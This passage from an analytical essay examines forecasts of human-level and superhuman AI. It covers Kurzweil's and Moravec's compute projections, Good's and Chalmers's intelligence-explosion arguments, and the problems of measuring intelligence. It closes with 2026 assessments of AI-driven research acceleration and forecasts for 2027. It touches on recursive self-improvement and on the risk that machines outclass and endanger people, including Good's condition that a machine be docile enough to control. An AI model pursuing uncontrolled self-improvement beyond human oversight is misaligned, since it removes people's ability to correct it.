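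Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020. It bought at most a hundredth of that, and it still buys far less than he predicted. His date for the software looks good. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet, running until 2029, on a much harder version of this Turing test, with interviews lasting hours. If he wins, he will have been right about the date even though the hardware was late and the software didn't come from reverse-engineering the brain.

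Landauer's estimate was the worst guide to when human-level machines would arrive. Merkle concluded in 1988 that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". Home computers had a few hundred megabytes of storage by the mid-1990s, but they couldn't hold a decent conversation until about 25 years later.

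Those who said that ideas were missing also have a good case. Go programs became strong in 2016 by learning from millions of positions, and language models rely on the transformer, which dates from 2017. But these ideas worked as well as they did because researchers could run them on a huge scale. McCarthy saw heavy computation as a sign that designers didn't understand a task. He was probably right, but designers were able to succeed without that understanding.

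It is too early to judge these forecasts conclusively, because machines have not reached human level in everything. AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same year that the best models averaged only 86 percent at answering easy questions consistently. Cotra's original median of 2052 looks much too late, and the dates around 2030 that Moravec and Kurzweil favoured look reasonable.

That is some evidence for the proxy claim, but less than it appears. The amount of text on the internet, the number of AI researchers and the money invested in AI also grew rapidly over the same decades, and someone could have predicted the same date by extending one of those trends to a well-chosen threshold. Moravec had used the same kind of argument in 1988 to predict a date of 2010.

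An accurate prediction of when machines reach human level would not support the identity claim. The 2005 Blue Gene had more than enough speed and memory to run Qwen 3.8 27B, but without the model's parameters it could not have held a conversation, and neither could a laptop with the parameters deleted. Training the model on Blue Gene would have taken about 275 years.

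## What more resources imply above the human level

Forecasts of human-level machines can use people as the standard of comparison. No such standard exists above that level, and writers often use multiples instead, predicting machines a million or a billion times more intelligent than we are. The meaning of these multiples depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### A million times more intelligent

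We can say that one hard drive holds a million times as much as another because storage has a true zero and equal units. IQ has neither, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation.

Elo ratings can express a difference in chess skill as a kind of multiple. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A grandmaster rated 2700 should therefore outscore a beginner rated 300 by a million to one, but hardly anyone would call the grandmaster a million times as intelligent, even at chess.

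Effective compute is a better candidate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gap between two models as how much more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer one. They may use only the algorithms of their own time, with about three months to adapt them. The definition compares performance but expresses the result as an amount of computing power. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in Alexander's review, effective compute rises a millionfold in just under six years, so matching the best models of 2026 with the methods of 2020 would have taken roughly a million times the computing power used for GPT-3. That figure doesn't measure how much more the newer models can do. It also assumes that the old methods could eventually have matched them, and Vinge's fast dog suggests that some methods might not.

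Kurzweil made the boldest claim of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He gave each brain 10¹⁶ calculations per second and rounded the population up to ten billion. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing:

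Humanity: 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

Machines: 10²⁶ × (10¹² / 10³) = 10³⁵ calculations per second

This sum uses only prices, numbers of people and rates of calculation, so the billion is a ratio of processing power. It is also a ratio of intelligence only if one accepts the identity claim. Other measures give very different results for the same hardware. A chess program that examines every line of play could look about six half-moves further ahead with a billionfold speed-up. Under Altman's formula, the same speed-up would bring nine times the gain of a tenfold one.

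History is another reason for doubt. The world has about 17 times as many people as it had in 1500, and so about 17 times as much brainpower by Kurzweil's method of counting. Human capabilities have grown far more than that, mostly because of knowledge, tools and institutions.

The hardware may also be impossible to power. Even at the physical limit of efficiency that Carlsmith used for ordinary computing, 10³⁵ operations per second would take nearly 300 terawatts, about 15 times humanity's present energy use. Kurzweil hoped to avoid this limit with reversible computing, which doesn't erase information and could in principle use much less energy.

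### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, in the way people are cleverer than other animals.

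A resource definition can express speed easily, because the same program simply performs more operations per second. Numbers look just as easy to express, since a million copies of a program need a million times the hardware. But a million minds at normal speed perform the same number of operations per second as one mind at a million times normal speed, and they can't do the same things. Suppose that a tenth of the work in a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before. A million workers can share the rest, but they can't shorten that tenth:

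speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,000,000) ≈ 10

The million workers finish ten times sooner than one worker would. The fast mind finishes a million times sooner, unless it has to wait for a step such as growing cells in a dish. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did about a hundred years of combined work in 88 hours, which helped only because they could divide the problem. A count of operations per second doesn't show how well the work divides, or whether a million copies would all make the same mistake.

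Quality is the form that a resource definition can't express, because two programs can differ in quality while running on identical computers. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, which supports using brain size as a proxy for intelligence among closely related animals. But we can't infer from this what the same program would gain from a larger computer.

Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually create the other two. A fast enough mind could spend a thousand subjective years learning to design a better one. This possibility is the basis of the best-known argument about what lies beyond the human level.

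### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, published the argument in 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

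Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

The first three steps require only that a machine be better than people at each activity, including design, so they don't need a scale of intelligence. The fourth step requires more, because machines could keep improving forever without an explosion. If the first generation improves on its makers by one unit, and each later generation improves by half as much as the one before, the total improvement never reaches two units.

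In 2010 Chalmers published a more careful version:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise allows for what Chalmers called defeaters, such as a war or a decision to stop. He expected AI within centuries and each later stage within decades of the one before. He supported the first premise by arguing that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence and that engineers should be able to do the same. The second premise assumes that engineers will use a method they can improve further, for example with a better training algorithm.

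The argument's third premise requires a measure of intelligence. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the hundredth is about 14,000 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But "10 percent more intelligent" has no meaning on a scale like IQ.

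Chalmers recognised the problem and offered a version of the argument that doesn't require measuring intelligence as a whole. It requires some capacity G that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with even more. It also requires that some ability we care about, such as scientific discovery, increase with G. Neither has to be called intelligence, but someone still has to find such a capacity and measure it.

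Processing power is a poor choice for G. A computer with more of it is not automatically better at making chips, and chip factories take years to build. The current debate is mostly about software, especially whether AI systems could find better training methods for existing chips. If a system made itself vastly more capable this way on the same hardware, its storage, speed and bandwidth would not change, so by those three measures there would have been no intelligence explosion.

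### Steady and explosive at once

Suppose that an AI system takes a long test every year, starts at zero and gets 10 percentage points more of the answers right each year. If *s* is the share it gets right, its growth equation is

ds/dt = 1/10,

which is a straight line. Someone else might record how many questions it answers per mistake. That number is q = 1/(1 − s), and its growth equation is

dq/dt = q²/10.

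By this measure, the better the system gets, the faster it improves, and *q* reaches infinity at the end of the tenth year.

| Year | Answers right | Questions per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.99 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Both columns describe the same answers. A student who only needs to pass would care about the share of right answers, while a company deciding how long to leave the system unsupervised would care more about the number of questions per mistake.

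*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a comment on an online forum, proposes testing for an explosion by checking whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. The system in the table passes this test if we measure questions per mistake, which took five years to rise from 1 to 2 but only two and a half to rise from 2 to 4. It fails if we measure the share of right answers, which took one year to rise from 10 to 20 percent and two to rise from 20 to 40 percent.

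The date of an event doesn't depend on the scale in this way. In every column, the system gets 99 percent right late in the tenth year. A forecast of when machines will take over AI research is therefore clearer than a forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially.

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in 2018 that self-improvement is not enough for an explosion, since a system can keep improving at a constant or falling rate. He noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in roughly a straight line for decades while their hardware improved exponentially. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, which is exponential growth. But the odds don't double any faster over time, so by the forum comment's test chess shows no explosion on either scale. Felten's example is a weaker guide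 to the future because those chess programs were not designing their successors.

### Harder problems and more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that ideas become harder to find, so each round of self-improvement should take more work than the last. He cited economists led by Nicholas Bloom, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

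The same figures can also support the opposite view. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of density. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers rose in step with density, they would have multiplied far more than the increasing difficulty required. In a simple model, growth becomes explosive if each doubling of research effort more than doubles output and that output feeds back into effort.

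Chips also needed new factories and years of experiments, so this return of five to one may not hold for AI. Estimates for various kinds of software range from below one to one to above it. Thorstad is therefore right that Good's argument leaves out diminishing returns, but their existence is not enough to refute it.

Chollet attacked the argument more broadly in a 2017 essay. He wrote that "general" intelligence does not exist, because every mind is specialised for its own situation, and that a human brain depends on a human body and culture. He also argued that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation. Science already improves itself, since its discoveries help scientists make more discoveries. But Chollet thought it had progressed at a steady rate while consuming exponentially more resources.

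He also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using an old rule for predicting coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

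After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 on the next toss. If every sequence of tosses is equally likely, the rule is useless, because the next toss doesn't depend on the earlier ones. But if some coins are biased, the rule's estimates soon approach the bias of any coin, which makes it more general than a program that always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. A person is more general still and can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and almost all of these have no patterns to find. Our world has many, and humans, unlike octopuses, have learned enough of them to walk on the Moon.

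This is a convincing answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, but Yudkowsky's answer about culture is less convincing. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go to a superhuman level in three days without studying any human games, and noted that human civilisation also had to teach itself. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of simulated games and get each result immediately. A system testing whether a new drug is safe has to wait to see how patients respond. Yudkowsky said that he was assessing Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an explosion will happen.

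### How far ahead a machine can see

Lawrence, who proposed the embodiment factor, objected in a 2016 response to Bostrom's book that the book paid too little attention to uncertainty. In many systems, a small gap in our knowledge grows until it ruins our predictions, and extra computing power can't supply the missing data.

Weather forecasting shows how severe this limit can be. If small errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by about 20 days, the time errors take to double ten times. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more days. The gain in the real atmosphere is smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest. With the same instruments, a faster computer soon stops improving the forecast.

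In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), the researcher Kaj Sotala accepted that prediction has real limits but concluded that AI could still improve substantially on people, because people are nowhere near those limits. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, some volunteers predicted political events much better than others with access to the same news, which supports Sotala's conclusion. A machine can also get by with short forecasts if it revises its plans often enough, as drivers do in traffic.

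Lawrence's objection therefore counts against the claim that a billion times the computing power would bring a billion times the foresight. It is weaker against the prediction that machines will far outperform people, because people also have to act in an unpredictable world.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption behind all these multiples. They argue that we cannot rank all minds on a single scale without making arbitrary choices. A general intelligence can achieve many goals in many environments, but there is no uniquely correct list of goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible might give it a very different score.

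Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to treating people as the standard. Humans learn languages easily but have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly. We would think it unfair for a dolphin to judge us by our echolocation. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising errors in others. If they are right, a system could make silly errors despite having great general intelligence, or get a high IQ score without having it.

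If intelligence is not a single quantity, the claim that it will grow exponentially has no clear meaning. Forecasters can still plot the growth of individual abilities.

Some systems can be ranked without a single scale of intelligence. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten components that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Weights matter when each system is better at something, as with GPT-5 and a person. A superintelligent system, which would far exceed people in virtually all domains, would rank above them under almost any reasonable weights. This definition allows for a few strange failures, although people may disagree about how many are too many.

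Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares accept the objection that intelligence is not one quantity and that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI. But in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they deny that this makes AI any safer. They point out that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, yet people still far outclass chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between machines and us.

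This reply seems right. Chimpanzees beat people at some short tests of visual memory, but this hasn't protected their forests. Similarly, machines could be dangerous even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. But forecasters still need measurements to estimate how large the gap between machines and people will become and how soon it will open.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

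The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures performance on benchmarks rather than resources. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimated rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year, and a different scale would give a different multiple.

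The estimate also depends on the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. These results are consistent with METR's emphasis on well-specified tasks, but they don't show whether models are improving as quickly at messier work.

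In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster AI must be making researchers. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and of the methods' efficiency. If methods supply two-thirds of the growth and training compute one-third, doubling the total while training compute grows as before requires methods to supply five-thirds of the original total, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra settled on a range of two to three times.

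Finding better methods requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the improvement, so finding better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra guessed that the increase now has to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. The same acceleration is therefore about twofold when measured by capability, two- to threefold by the discovery of better methods, and perhaps tenfold by labour.

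METR guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to give its faster researchers more of it. Tadepalli uses this formula:

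software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if experimental compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after counting the extra compute. If so, compute explains much of an acceleration that METR attributed mostly to AI. The public can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure.

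*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process that Good described. METR's finding is evidence against Thorstad's expectation, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### How well models choose experiments

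A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill, called experimental research taste, on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code on a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

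A model's compute multiplier compares the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given score with the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier measures efficiency, so using more computing power to reach the same score lowers it.

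The study also includes a real example of two scales showing the same progress differently. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the final scores of the same runs, ignoring how long each took to reach its score.

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14 months | 3 months |
| Final score relative to the expert | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

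One likely reason is that scores rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert reaches 90 percent of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach that 90 percent has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. If its successor matches the expert's full score in 40 hours, its score is only a ninth higher, but the multiplier has quadrupled to 1. The multiplier should matter to someone paying for computing time, but anyone who wants the best possible result should look at the score.

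Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that a multiplier of 2 means the work takes half the time on the same hardware, not that it needs half the hardware. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. One fast mind differs from many slow ones in the same way. The tasks gave quick feedback and were easy to check, which probably made them easier for models than much real research.

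### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that improvements in research taste alone would produce an explosion from 51 to 88 percent, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They present this as an illustration, since it assumes that their eight tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the three-month doublings continue.

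The AI Futures Project published its own update in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly forecast a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The definition describes what a system can accomplish, and it doesn't mention storage or speed. Because it names an event, it also avoids the need for a scale of intelligence. But to estimate the date, they had to choose which trends to extend:

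| What the method extends | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

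Computing power is one of the inputs to the full model, but none of these trends measures the amount of hardware. Unlike Kurzweil and Moravec, today's forecasters can measure the research itself, though the measurements are new and partly secret, and some rely on employees' impressions.

All the forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, a slightly lower standard than superintelligence, which requires a large margin. METR's report was their biggest reason for changing their minds. They estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent even in their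 most aggressive forecast.
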